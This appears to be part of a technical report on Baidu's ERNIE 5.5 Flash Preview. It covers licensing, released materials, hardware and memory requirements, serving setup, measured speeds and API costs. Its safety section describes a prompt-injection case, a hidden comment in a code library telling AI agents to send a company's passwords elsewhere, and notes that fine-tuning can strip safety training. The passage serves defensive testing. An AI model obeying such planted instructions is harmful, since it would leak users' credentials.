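The licence lets anyone copy, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the weights, for profit or not. It is free, worldwide and irrevocable. It applies to companies of any size and has no list of banned uses. If Baidu releases a later version under stricter terms, people who already have this one keep their rights to it. A company should still save the licence file with the weights, because the "apache-2.0" label that Local Model Watch lists for the repository is only a tag, not the licence text.

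The conditions apply when a company gives a copy of the model to someone else. It must then:

- include a copy of the licence
- state prominently in any files it changed that it changed them
- keep Baidu's copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices
- pass on the credits in the NOTICE file, if Baidu supplied one.

The company doesn't have to publish its changes, and it may put its own terms on them. Copyleft licences such as the GPL, by contrast, require anyone who distributes a modified program to offer its source code under the same licence. Apache 2.0 also doesn't restrict how the model's output is used, so a company may train another model on Preview's answers. Many API contracts forbid this if the new model would compete with the provider's, so a customer of the hosted version should check Baidu's terms first.

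### Patents, trademarks and liability

Apache 2.0 includes a licence to any Baidu patents that people would necessarily infringe by using Preview as released. It doesn't cover other companies' patents, including any held by DeepSeek, which developed much of the attention design.

It is less clear whether the licence covers patents on training methods. If Baidu has a patent on ECHO, a company that drafts tokens with Preview's last layer is probably safe, because the released model is built to work that way. A company that also fine-tunes the model with ECHO is using the training method itself, and Baidu could argue that the licence doesn't cover this because the released files don't "necessarily" infringe a patent on training.

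A company loses its licence to Baidu's patents in Preview if it sues anyone on the grounds that Preview itself infringes a patent. The patent licence ends on the day the company files the lawsuit, but it keeps the copyright licence. For example, a company would lose the patent licence if it sued a competitor for using Preview and claimed that the model's router copies its invention. A lawsuit over Baidu's search engine would not end the licence.

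The licence permits use of Baidu's trademarks only as is customary for describing where the model came from. A company can write "based on ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview" in its documentation, but it would need Baidu's permission to sell a product called "ERNIE Debugger".

Baidu also provides the model "as is". It doesn't promise that Preview works or that the weights infringe nobody's rights, and it accepts almost no liability for damage.

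### Selling a fine-tuned Preview

Suppose the company in the login example fine-tunes Preview on 20,000 of its old bug reports and repairs, and sells the result as a fault-finding tool. If customers send their code to the company's servers, they don't receive a copy of the model, so the conditions on redistribution don't apply. The company can keep the fine-tuned weights and its training data secret.

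If customers install the tool on their own machines, the company has to meet the licence's conditions. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most or all of the weight files, and each changed file needs a notice. Baidu distributes the weights as safetensors files, whose headers have room for text, so the company can put the notice there and repeat it in the documentation. If the company instead trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software combines with Preview's, Baidu's files stay unchanged and need no such notice.

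The company can charge any price and forbid customers from reselling its version. Customers can still download the original Preview for free, so they are paying for what the 20,000 bug reports added and for support.

The company that sells the tool also takes on the risk. If the tool tries to fix a login fault by switching off the session time limit, and an intruder then gets in through an old session, the customer will turn to the company for compensation. The company is unlikely to recover that money from Baidu. It may offer customers a warranty, but only in its own name, and it must cover Baidu's costs if the warranty leads to a claim against Baidu.

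### The separate licence for Base

The software directory TrustList, in its listing *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base*, names the other licence as the "ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base Model License Agreement v1.0" and describes it as Baidu's own agreement, not a standard open-source licence. TechNode also reports that Base has separate terms. *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* refers to "an open-source license" without naming one, so TrustList's more specific account is more likely to be right.

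Neither TrustList nor TechNode describes the licence's terms. TrustList advises reading the agreement before commercial use and says its staff had not read it in full. It isn't clear from the licence's name whether Baidu allows commercial use, but custom licences for other models show which clauses to look for.

| Subject | Preview, under Apache 2.0 | What to look for in the Base agreement |
|---|---|---|
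| Commercial use | Allowed for companies of any size | A size limit. Meta's Llama licences require separate permission above 700 million monthly users. |
| Redistribution | Allowed, with the company's own terms on its changes | A duty to pass the same agreement on to every recipient |
| Attribution | Licence copy, existing notices and a notice of changes | Required wording, such as "Built with Llama" |
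| Prohibited uses | None in the licence | A list of banned uses, or excluded regions. Tencent has excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from some Hunyuan licences. |
| Patents | Licensed, unless the company sues over the model | Whether Baidu licenses any patents at all |
| Duration | Irrevocable | A right for Baidu to end or change the agreement |

The custom licence for Base is a step back from the ERNIE 4.5 series, where Apache 2.0 covered the base models too, as the page for Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 VL 424B A47B Base PT* shows. It is also odd to put special terms on the unfinished model when the finished one is free for almost any use. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that Baidu wanted to ban harmful uses of a model that has had no safety training, or that it settled on Apache 2.0 only after it released Base.

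Now suppose the company starts from Base and trains it further on a large collection of its own code. Before paying for the training, it needs to know whether it may sell the resulting model and whether its customers would have to accept Baidu's agreement. It should save the version of the agreement that came with its download and ask Baidu in writing about anything unclear. If the terms don't suit the company, it can train Preview on the same code instead, although further training on raw text may weaken Preview's ability to follow instructions.

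The company might also combine the two models. Base and Preview have the same architecture, so it can subtract one set of weights from the other and add the difference to its own model:

W_new = W_company + (W_Preview − W_Base).

If a particular weight is 0.40 in Base, 0.43 in Preview and 0.35 in the company's model, adding the difference between Preview and Base to the company's weight gives 0.38. Doing this for every weight can transfer some of Preview's ability to follow instructions without repeating the post-training. But the new model is derived from both releases, so the company would have to comply with both licences.

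### Whether the Base terms reach Preview

The Base agreement probably doesn't cover Preview, even though Baidu made Preview by changing the weights of Base. Baidu owns Base, so it doesn't need a licence to use it and can release different versions on different terms. It released Preview under Apache 2.0, which covers everything in the release that Baidu has the right to license, including whatever remains of Base.

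A company that downloads only Preview also has no reason to accept the Base agreement. It should check that the licence file is the standard Apache text and that nothing else in the repository adds conditions from the Base agreement.

The position is less clear for a company that has accepted both licences. Some model licences restrict what a user may build with the model's output, or define "derivative" broadly enough to include models trained on that output. If the Base agreement has such a clause, its terms could apply to a project that uses text generated by Base, even if the project otherwise uses only Preview. The company can avoid the problem by keeping its Base and Preview projects separate and recording which model produced which data.

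In many countries it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, since they are numbers calculated in training. If it doesn't, the conditions of Apache 2.0 may be hard to enforce. The Base agreement might still bind anyone who accepted it, because a contract doesn't depend on copyright.

### What Baidu published

Baidu published the weights of both models, the tokenizer and a model card for Preview. According to 智东西, Base also came with links to a technical blog post, a vLLM plugin and an SGLang guide. The model card for Preview refers to three research papers, on ECHO, Virtual Head Attention and Multi-Router.

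These papers cover individual components and don't describe how Baidu trained Preview as a whole. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the complete previous-generation model, but Baidu withheld that model's weights. Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash, but the release material doesn't link to an equivalent report.

Baidu hasn't published the training data. It names the main kinds of text and some of its filtering methods, but doesn't list the websites, repositories or books it used. Companies therefore can't find out whether Baidu trained on their code, and researchers can't check whether the data overlaps with benchmarks. Overlap is a particular concern for coding tests, because the data included bug reports and their fixes, and many coding benchmarks come from the same kind of public record.

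The links for Base don't lead to any training code. The Decoder reported that Baidu released developer tools with ERNIE 4.5, including a training toolkit called ERNIEKit. Developers can fine-tune ERNIE 5.5 Flash with general-purpose software, but they will have to make sure the software supports the model's unusual attention layers and several routers.

Baidu gives even less detail about post-training. It has announced how many workspaces and coding tasks it built, but hasn't released the tasks or explained how it scored the model's attempts. Other developers can train Preview further, but they can't repeat the steps that turned Base into Preview.

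### Open weights and open-source AI

Like much of the Chinese coverage, 紫牛新闻's *2800 亿参数、140 亿激活，文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源* (2026) describes Preview as formally "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has a stricter standard for AI. Its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires a developer to release everything a skilled person would need to study and modify the system.

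| Part | What the OSI requires | What Baidu released |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The weights, under terms the OSI accepts | Preview qualifies. Base has Baidu's own terms. |
| Code to run the model | Complete code, including the tokenizer | Tokenizer and support for vLLM and SGLang |
| Code to train the model | Complete code, including data filtering and settings | No training code among the links for Base |
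| Information about data | Sources, selection and processing, in enough detail to build a substantially equivalent system | General categories, methods and totals |

Preview is therefore an open-weight model but not open-source AI in the OSI's sense. Apache 2.0 doesn't change this, because it covers only the files Baidu released. Few large models meet the standard. Two that do are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Both developers published their training data and code.

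Some critics consider the OSI definition too weak because it lets developers describe data they can't legally share instead of publishing it. Others think it requires more than most users need, since fine-tuning needs only the weights. The second argument is convincing for the company with the login fault. Even with all the data and code, repeating the pre-training would take nearly two million GPU-hours, if each GPU achieved 400 trillion operations a second. The missing material matters more to people who want to audit the model, for example to find out where it learned a particular error or whether its training data contained personal information.

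### Safety tests and the controls of the hosted service

Baidu's model card compares Preview with other models on 20 benchmarks. The 13 that Local Model Watch reproduces cover coding, office work, tool use, reasoning and long documents, but not safety. Baidu's announcement of Base has sections on architecture, training and evaluation, but none on safety. The news coverage doesn't mention any tests of whether Preview refuses dangerous requests, resists attempts to get around its refusals or could help someone attack computer systems. Baidu may have run such tests without publishing the results.

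Preview can use tools, so unsafe behaviour could include harmful actions. For example, the repository in the login example might include a library from the internet in which someone has hidden a comment instructing AI systems to send the company's passwords to an outside address. An agent that follows the comment could leak the passwords. Before using the agent, the company can plant similar but harmless instructions in test repositories and count how often Preview follows them. If it follows none of 50, the true rate could still be as high as 6% (with 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to attacks similar to those tested.

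Any refusals that Preview learned in post-training come with the downloaded weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to break the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that even harmless training data weakened it. The company should therefore repeat its safety tests after training Preview on its bug reports. Base has had no post-training, so anyone who builds a product on it has to add refusals themselves.

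Baidu has more control over the hosted version because it runs the servers. It can filter requests and answers, limit each customer's usage, keep records and close accounts. Chinese rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public, including through an API, to stop illegal output and act against users who break the law. For customers outside China, Baidu AI Cloud's (2025) user agreement covers accounts on its international site, though individual models may have further terms.

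None of these controls comes with the weights. A company that runs Preview itself has to decide who may use it, what to log and which tools the model can reach. In the login example, the company could give the model read-only access to the code, run its tests on a machine with no internet connection and require a programmer to approve every change. If Baidu later finds a serious fault, it can fix the hosted model for all its customers at once, but it can't withdraw or fix downloaded copies.

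## What it takes to run the weights

The smallest version of Preview takes up about 167 gigabytes, so it needs several ordinary data-centre GPUs or one very large one. The KV cache takes roughly another 8 gigabytes for a request that fills the context window.

### BF16, FP8 and FP4

A model's size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. For 280 billion parameters, that gives 560 gigabytes in BF16 (16 bits), 280 in FP8 and 140 in FP4, though the real files are larger.

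| Format | 280 billion parameters, GB | vLLM's figure, GB | vLLM's figure without a 20% allowance, GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 560 | 688 | 573 |
| FP8 | 280 | 347 | 289 |
| MXFP4 | 140 | 200 | 167 |

The middle column comes from vLLM's *Ernie (Baidu)*, an index of launch recipes. The index doesn't label its figures, but vLLM calculates memory needs for its recipes with a formula that apparently adds 20% to the size of the weights. For example, an older ERNIE model with 28 billion parameters takes 56 GB in BF16, and the index lists 67 GB. Without the extra 20%, the BF16 figure for ERNIE 5.5 Flash is 573 GB, which fits the 286 billion parameters listed on Baidu's Hugging Face page.

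MXFP4 is a form of FP4 in which each block of 32 parameters shares an eight-bit scaling factor, for an average of 4.25 bits per parameter. The scaling factor is necessary because a four-bit number can take only 16 values. In a block with a scale of 1/128, the available values nearest to 0.020 are 0.0156 and 0.0234, so a parameter of 0.020 becomes 0.0234, an error of 17%. Some parts of a model tolerate such errors better than others.

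Baidu appears to store only the routed experts in four bits and leave the rest in BF16, which would explain the 167 GB size. At 4.25 bits each, about 277 billion expert parameters would take 147 GB, and the other 9 or 10 billion parameters would add 19 GB, for a total of 166 GB.

If that is right, the FP4 version isn't necessarily the fastest for a single user. For each token, the chip would read about 20 GB for the FP4 version (2.8 GB of experts and about 17 GB of everything else) and about 15 GB for the FP8 version. With many users at once, the chip reads most of the experts in every pass, which favors the FP4 version.

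The choice also depends on the chip. Nvidia's H100 and H200 calculate directly in FP8, and its newer Blackwell chips also do so in FP4. On an older chip, the software has to expand the numbers before multiplying them, so the smaller formats save memory but not calculation. The BF16 version needs 573 GB of disk space and is mainly useful for fine-tuning and making other compressed versions. Baidu keeps it in a separate repository with "BF16" in the name, according to Local Model Watch for Preview and 智东西 for Base.

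### Why every expert has to be in memory

Each token may need a different set of ten experts from the 512 in a layer. If the router chose at random, a layer would have used 86% of its experts after 100 tokens and all but one or two after 300. Tokens in the same document have more in common, so their experts overlap more and the share rises more slowly, but a long answer will still need most of the experts.

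Reading experts from disk for each token would be very slow. In FP8, the routed experts for one token take up 5.3 GB, and a fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB a second, so each token would take about three quarters of a second. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026), a tutorial on running another large model, describes local use as keeping all the weights in GPU memory. Some of the experts can be kept in system memory instead, but the model then runs considerably slower.

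### How much memory one request needs

The cache for a full window has about 6.6 million entries, almost all of them in the six MLA layers. Their size in bytes depends on how many numbers each entry holds. Baidu gives 512 for the HCA heads, but its announcement doesn't include a figure for the MLA entries. DeepSeek uses 576 numbers per token, which would also explain the 1.12 kilobytes that Ding and colleagues measured in Baidu's test models. The estimate below assumes 576 numbers in the MLA layers, 16-bit storage, indexer keys of 128 bytes, and a single entry shared by all the heads in an HCA layer.

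| Part of the cache | Layers | Bytes per entry | Bytes per token of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLA entries | 6 | 1,152 | 6,912 |
| Indexer keys | 6 | 128 | 768 |
| HCA entries, one per 128 tokens | 37 | 1,024 | 296 |
| Total | | | 7,976 |

At about 8 kilobytes per token, a request of 100,000 tokens needs 0.8 GB of memory and a full window needs 8.4 GB. The example repository takes 6.4 GB, plus 0.8 GB if the model reasons for another 100,000 tokens. A model with 43 ordinary GQA layers, each storing eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token, would need 185 GB for a full window.

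Storing the MLA and HCA entries in eight bits would reduce the full-window figure to about 4.6 GB. This would nearly double the number of requests that fit, but rounding the entries could make it harder for the MLA layers to distinguish near-identical lines.

### What fits on which machine

When an engine splits a model across several GPUs, it normally divides the attention heads among them. In an MLA layer, all the heads use the same compressed entry, so every GPU needs a copy of it. Eight GPUs that split the model this way can therefore hold no more requests than fit in one GPU's free memory.

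The engine can avoid the copies with data-parallel attention, which assigns each request to one GPU that does all the attention work for it. This approach multiplies the total cache space, but each GPU needs its own copy of the attention weights.

The table assumes that the engine can use 90% of each GPU's memory and needs 4 GB of that as working space. It also assumes 6 billion attention parameters, stored in 16 bits except in the FP8 version. In the last two columns, the first number is for a copied cache and the second is for data-parallel attention. The counts for 100,000 tokens are rounded.

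| Machine | Format | Free per GPU, GB | Full-length requests | 100,000-token requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 80 GB | FP4 | 26 | 3 / 8 | 30 / 80 |
| 8 × 80 GB | FP4 | 47 | 5 / 32 | 60 / 360 |
| 8 × 80 GB | FP8 | 32 | 3 / 24 | 40 / 260 |
| 8 × 141 GB | FP8 | 87 | 10 / 72 | 110 / 820 |
| 8 × 141 GB | BF16 | 51 | 6 / 32 | 60 / 410 |
| 1 × 252 GB | FP4 | 56 | 6 | 70 |

Four 80 GB cards can't run the FP8 version, because its 289 GB of weights would take up all the memory the engine is allowed to use. Eight cards can't sensibly run the BF16 version, which would put nearly 72 GB of weights on each. These limits agree with vLLM's *ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-PT*, whose recipe for an older 300-billion-parameter ERNIE model calls for eight 80 GB cards in FP8 and sixteen in BF16.

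For the company with the login fault, four 80 GB cards are enough. Two 141 GB cards would also work and leave about 39 GB free on each. Either machine may still be too slow for a whole team, because a GPU with room for 80 requests will serve each of them slowly.

The last row of the table is a workstation, the DGX Station. Its GB300 chip has 252 GB of GPU memory, according to *GPU 한 장에 안 들어가는 GLM-5.3 753B 모델을 DGX Station 2대에 나눠* (2026), a Korean summary of NVIDIA's tutorial. The FP4 version of Preview fits in that memory and leaves room for six full-length requests, but the FP8 version is far too large.

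### Running part of the model from system memory

A cheaper workstation might have a 96 GB graphics card and 256 GB of system memory. With the same allowances, the card has about 82 GB for the model. The attention layers and other parts that every token uses take 19 GB, and the cache for one full-length request takes 8.4 GB. That leaves about 55 GB for experts, so the other 92 GB of experts must go in system memory.

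Generation speed depends heavily on how the software uses those 92 GB. If it copies all of them to the card for every pass, each pass takes at least 1.4 seconds over a 64 GB-per-second connection. If it copies only the experts that a token needs, it moves about 1.8 GB in 0.03 seconds, which limits generation to around 36 tokens per second. Some engines instead leave the experts where they are and run them on the main processor. This avoids the transfer, but the speed then depends on how fast the processor and its memory are.

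Reading a long input is slow on such a machine even with good software. Suppose the engine reads the repository in 98 pieces of about 8,192 tokens. Each piece uses nearly every expert, so the engine may have to move all 92 GB each time. The transfers alone would take about 140 seconds in total, so the user would wait minutes for the first word of the answer.

vLLM's "--cpu-offload-gb" setting moves a chosen amount of the weights to system memory. vLLM's *Ernie4.5 VL* uses it to fit an older 424-billion-parameter ERNIE model onto eight 80 GB cards by offloading 50 GB per card, but recommends this only for testing that the model works.

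### Setting up SGLang or vLLM

Preview runs on SGLang and vLLM, according to TechNode and 紫牛新闻. SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* lists ERNIE-5.5-Flash from 5 November, the day Baidu released Base, and mentions drafting with ECHO. The model needs vLLM 0.32.0 or later. NVIDIA's mid-November tutorial uses 0.30.0, so an installation a few weeks old may be unable to load Preview. Baidu published its own vLLM plugin with Base, and users may have relied on the plugin until vLLM supported the model directly.

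For eight 80 GB cards and the example repository, a basic vLLM command has this form:

```
vllm serve baidu/ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Preview \
  --tensor-parallel-size 8 \
  --max-model-len 900000 \
  --gpu-memory-utilization 0.90 \
  --max-num-batched-tokens 8192
```

SGLang has equivalents for these settings, and both engines need a few more for drafting and tool use.

| Purpose | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
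| Number of GPUs that share each layer | --tensor-parallel-size | --tp-size |
| Longest input and output combined | --max-model-len | --context-length |
| Share of GPU memory the engine may use | --gpu-memory-utilization | --mem-fraction-static |
| Tokens processed in one step | --max-num-batched-tokens | --chunked-prefill-size |
| Drafting | --speculative-config | --speculative-algorithm |
| Separating reasoning from the answer | --reasoning-parser | --reasoning-parser |
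| Recognizing tool calls | --tool-call-parser | --tool-call-parser |

The two memory settings differ slightly. SGLang's share covers only the weights and the cache, while vLLM's also includes working space.

**Splitting the model.** Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among the GPUs, which then have to exchange results in every layer. It works well over the fast links inside a server but poorly over an ordinary network. The model's 64 attention heads divide evenly among four or eight GPUs. Expert parallelism, a common addition for MoE models, places complete experts on each GPU, which comes to 64 per layer on a machine with eight GPUs. This keeps the matrices large enough for efficient calculation, but a GPU whose experts are selected unusually often can delay the others.

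**Maximum length.** A limit of 900,000 tokens covers the repository and 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* recommends setting a limit if the model's default length would cause memory problems. A limit also protects other users, because one full-length request takes as much cache as ten 100,000-token requests. The engine normally allocates cache as a request grows, so a high limit alone doesn't use up the memory.

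Red Hat explains that processing more **tokens per step** increases total throughput but can delay individual tokens. While the engine reads a large piece of one user's repository, other users have to wait for their next word. The number of tokens per step also affects working memory. An indexer that compares 8,192 new tokens with a full window produces 8.6 billion scores, which take up 34 GB at four bytes each. Unless the engine calculates them in smaller portions, a server that works on short inputs can run out of memory on a long one.

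**Drafting.** ECHO reuses the last layer, so the company doesn't need to download a separate draft model. Drafting stops helping on a fully loaded server, so SGLang's *Ling 3.0 flash*, a guide to another MoE model, uses it for the fastest reply to one user and turns it off for maximum throughput. A company can compare the speed with three drafts to the speed with drafting off, then repeat the test at its busiest time of day.

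**Parsers.** Preview produces its reasoning, tool calls and answer as one stream of text. The reasoning parser separates out the reasoning so that an application can hide or store it. The tool-call parser converts the model's text into the format of OpenAI's API, according to vLLM, and is used with the setting `--enable-auto-tool-choice`. If the company picks the wrong parser, the model may correctly output a call to run a login test, but the agent software will receive the call as ordinary text and never run the test. This looks like a weakness in the model, so it is worth testing one simple tool before anything harder.

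The parser names and drafting configuration are specific to the model, so a company should copy them from the ERNIE-5.5-Flash pages of vLLM's recipes or SGLang's cookbook, along with any other settings listed there. For example, vLLM's commands for the ERNIE 4.5 vision models include "--trust-remote-code", which lets the engine run Python files from the model's repository. If the Preview recipe also requires this flag, the company should read those files before running them and save the version it checked.

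When vLLM starts, it reports how many tokens of cache fit in the remaining memory. For the FP8 version on eight 80 GB cards with a copied cache, the estimate above is about 4 million. If the reported number is far lower, vLLM may be storing larger entries than assumed here or wasting memory in how it manages them. Layers with different cache sizes are harder to manage than identical ones. Baidu Geek Talk's *How Baidu’s vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin Powered MiMo Flash V2 on Kunlun XPU* describes mismatched cache dimensions as an obstacle when Baidu adapted a Xiaomi model with two kinds of attention. ERNIE 5.5 Flash also mixes two kinds.

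### The wait for the first token

Reading the 800,000-token repository takes about 22 quadrillion operations for the active parameters alone. Attention adds a good deal more at this length:

- The HCA layers need about 12 quadrillion operations to compare tokens with compressed blocks and combine the results.
- The indexers need about 2 quadrillion if each has four heads 128 numbers wide, or 31 quadrillion with the 64 heads in DeepSeek-V3.2's configuration.
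- The MLA layers' attention to selected tokens and the HCA layers' windows of recent tokens add about 1 quadrillion together.

Eight H200-class GPUs at 40% of their peak would therefore take between 12 and 21 seconds. Four would take twice as long, and so would eight at 20%, which is quite possible for a new architecture. An input of 100,000 tokens would take about a second on eight GPUs at 40%, because the attention work grows with the square of the length.

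Prefix caching avoids most of the wait for later questions about the same text. The engine keeps the cache from an earlier request, and if a new request starts with exactly the same tokens, the engine processes only what follows them. After the first question about the repository, the answer to the next one could start almost immediately.

The match has to begin at the first token. If the programmer puts today's date or the question before the code, everything after it counts as new. The repository should come first, with frequently edited files near the end and the question last. After a change at token 700,000, the model then has to reprocess only the last 100,000 tokens.

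Several users can also share one stored prefix. If ten programmers each ask about the repository and let the model reason for 100,000 tokens, separate caches would take 72 GB. Sharing the prefix reduces this to 6.4 GB for the repository and 8 GB for the ten continuations, which would fit beside the FP4 weights on four 80 GB cards even with a copied cache.

The engine deletes old prefixes when space runs short. SGLang's setup for Ling 3.0 flash includes an option to write reusable prefixes to external storage. If that option also works for Preview, loading the repository's 6.4 GB prefix from a solid-state drive at 7 GB a second would take about one second, much less than processing the code again.

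### llama.cpp, smaller versions and other chips

llama.cpp is an engine popular with people who run models on desktop computers, partly because it can leave experts in system memory and calculate them on the main processor. It needs specific code for each new architecture. ERNIE 5.5 Flash requires code for HCA, the sparse indexers, several routers per layer, hyper-connections and MultiMax. Someone may offer the weights in GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, before the standard version of the engine can run them, so a user should check that the installed release names this architecture. An implementation that leaves out the indexer could still produce good text, but it would become very slow on long inputs.

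Volunteers often publish versions of open models with fewer bits per parameter. The 286 billion parameters would take 125 GB at an average of 3.5 bits each, or 97 GB at 2.7 bits. The 125 GB version would fit on two 80 GB cards, with little room left for the cache.

Compressing this model below four bits is riskier than the size of the rounding errors suggests, because small errors can change which experts a router selects or which tokens an indexer keeps. A good compressed version leaves the routers and indexers in 16 bits, which takes little extra memory because both are small. Short questions may not reveal the damage, so users can run the planted-settings test from the section on long inputs with both the compressed and FP8 versions, at 5,000 tokens and at the longest length they need.

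Baidu has Preview running on its own Kunlun P800 chip, as its optimization work with ERNIE Evolve shows. Outside users of that chip would probably rely on the vLLM-Kunlun plugin. Baidu Geek Talk reports that two Baidu teams used the plugin to adapt Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2, a MoE model with 309 billion parameters, within two days, and that the model performed as well as it did on GPUs. Customers without Baidu's engineers would probably take longer.

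AMD's chips can also run recent MoE models in vLLM. The MI300X has 192 GB of memory, so one chip could hold the FP4 version, though with very little space for the cache. But support varies by model. vLLM's *Ling 3.0 flash* lists the MI300X and MI355X, along with several Nvidia chips, as validated hardware for that model. A buyer should look for a similar list for ERNIE 5.5 Flash.

### Speeds measured on similar models

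Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 is close to Preview in size, with 310 billion parameters and 15 billion active. *MiMo-V2.5 + DFlash speculative decoding on a 2× DGX Spark pair*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, gives speeds for a four-bit version on two of Nvidia's small desktop computers. Without drafting, the pair generated 22.3 tokens per second. With DFlash, the speed depended on the kind of text:

| Text | Tokens per second | Gain over no drafting |
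|---|---|---|
| Prose | 27.6 | 24% |
| Code | 45.4 | 104% |
| Mathematics | 55.1 | 147% |
| JSON (structured data) | 66.9 | 200% |

Generating 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take about an hour at the speed for prose and 37 minutes at the speed for code, compared with about eight minutes at Baidu's claimed speed for the hosted Preview.

Preview might well be slower than MiMo on this pair. Each DGX Spark has 128 GB of memory and reads about 273 GB per second. The FP4 version would fit, but if it has to read 20 GB per token, the two machines can't exceed 27 tokens per second without drafting, and real systems usually run well below that limit. ECHO would raise the speed, though how much again depends on the text.

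NVIDIA's own test used a much larger model, GLM-5.3, which takes up 464 GB in four bits and needed two DGX Stations. On 80 coding conversations, the pair produced 607.8 tokens per second in total with 16 requests at once, or 38 per request. With 32 requests, the total fell to 385.0, or 12 per request. The Korean summary doesn't explain the drop. A full cache may have caused it, since that can force an engine to interrupt requests and recalculate them later. A company should test to find the best number of simultaneous requests and make the engine queue any beyond that.

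The pair also couldn't use the model's full million-token context. NVIDIA's setup, which it still classes as experimental, limits the context to 98,304 tokens because of the order in which the vLLM image allocates memory. Each GPU has about 20 GB left after loading the weights, so an estimate based on free memory alone would be too high. The request counts for Preview above are likewise upper estimates, so a company should test a request of the length it needs before committing to a machine.

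NVIDIA didn't measure accuracy on the two workstations. The accuracy results on GLM-5.3's model card come from a different engine and machine, SGLang on eight B300 GPUs. Scores can differ between such setups if one rounds differently or has a bug, so a company that runs Preview in FP4 should compare some of the model's answers with the hosted API's.

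## What the API costs and when self-hosting is cheaper

Baidu charges for Preview by the token, with a higher price at busy times. Its launch prices, as 钛媒体 reported them on 11 November, are in yuan per million tokens:

| | Busy times | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 1 |
| Output | 8 | 4 |
| Input with the launch discount | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with the launch discount | 4 | 2 |

The 50% discount is temporary, and Baidu gave no end date for it when it announced the launch prices, so a budget should use the full prices. TechNode and 爱范儿 reported on the open weights two weeks after the launch and didn't mention any change in pricing.

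A request with 900,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs 0.9 × 2 + 0.01 × 8 = 1.88 yuan at busy times and 0.94 yuan at other times. The discount halves these prices to 0.94 and 0.47 yuan. Input makes up 96% of the bill. 雷峰网 calculates that filling a million-token window costs less than one yuan after the discount, which is true outside busy times, but at busy times it costs exactly one yuan.

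Other sellers had little to offer at launch. The price-tracking site modelcompare.dev (2026) listed "ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Preview (free)" on 12 November with two providers and no known price per token. On marketplaces such as OpenRouter, "free" usually means a promotional version with a daily request limit, which is enough for a trial but not for a company's daily work. More hosts may have added the model since 24 November, because the licence lets anyone sell access to it.

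### How an agent multiplies the bill

An agent normally resends the whole conversation to the model after each tool call. If a job starts with C tokens and each step adds d more, the total input over n steps is

nC + d · n(n − 1)/2.

Suppose an agent starts with the 800,000-token repository and takes 50 steps to find the login fault. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return the rest. The conversation never exceeds 900,000 tokens, but each step resends all of it, so the input totals 42.45 million tokens. The job costs 42.55 yuan outside busy times. A single request with the same repository and the same 25,000 tokens of output would cost 0.90 yuan.

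Many sellers charge less for cached input because prefix caching saves them from processing it again. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Mistral Large 4, cached input costs about 10% of the normal input price, according to the price list of Amplifying, a site that compares coding models. DeepSeek charges 2%. Baidu's launch prices don't include a separate rate for cached input, so the table shows three possibilities. The table also includes a job that starts with 40,000 tokens of selected files instead of the whole repository, and one with 170 steps, the median number of tool calls for Baidu's video jobs.

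| Cost of one job outside busy times, yuan | No cache discount | Cached input at 10% | Cached input at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, starting with the whole repository | 42.55 | 5.15 | 1.83 |
| 50 steps, starting with selected files | 4.55 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 170 steps, starting with 20,000 tokens | 32.47 | 3.88 | 1.33 |

Selecting files first saves more than a 10% cache rate does, and the company can combine the two. But the agent has to pick the right files, and in the login example the fault is in a different file from the symptom.

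A customer can find out whether Baidu discounts repeated input by sending the same 800,000-token request twice within a few minutes. Outside busy times, the input for both requests costs 1.60 yuan in total if there is no discount, and 0.88 yuan if Baidu charges 10% of the normal price for the repeat.

### Prices of similar models

Baidu's full prices are the same as DeepSeek's. When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, TechNode (2026) reported off-peak prices of 1 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output, and twice that at peak. Cached input costs 0.02 yuan. Baidu's discounted prices are therefore half of DeepSeek's, except possibly for cached input.

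The comparison below is in dollars, with Baidu's prices converted at seven yuan to the dollar. DeepSeek's dollar prices are from Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), which says they stayed the same when DeepSeek updated the model on 17 October. The prices for models that Baidu hosts for other developers are from modelcompare.dev. The remaining rows are from *Open-weight models, wholesale prices*, the price list of Doubleword, which runs open models cheaply for customers who can wait for the answer.

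| Model and seller | Input, $ per million | Output, $ per million | 900,000 in and 10,000 out, cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, Baidu, off-peak | 0.14 | 0.57 | 13.4 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, Baidu, busy | 0.29 | 1.14 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.60 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek, peak | 0.30 | 1.20 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, Baidu | 0.28 | 1.13 | 26.3 |
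| GLM-5.3-Flash, Baidu | 0.15 | 0.50 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, Doubleword, batch | 0.08 | 0.30 | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Doubleword, batch | 0.08 | 0.25 | 7.5 |

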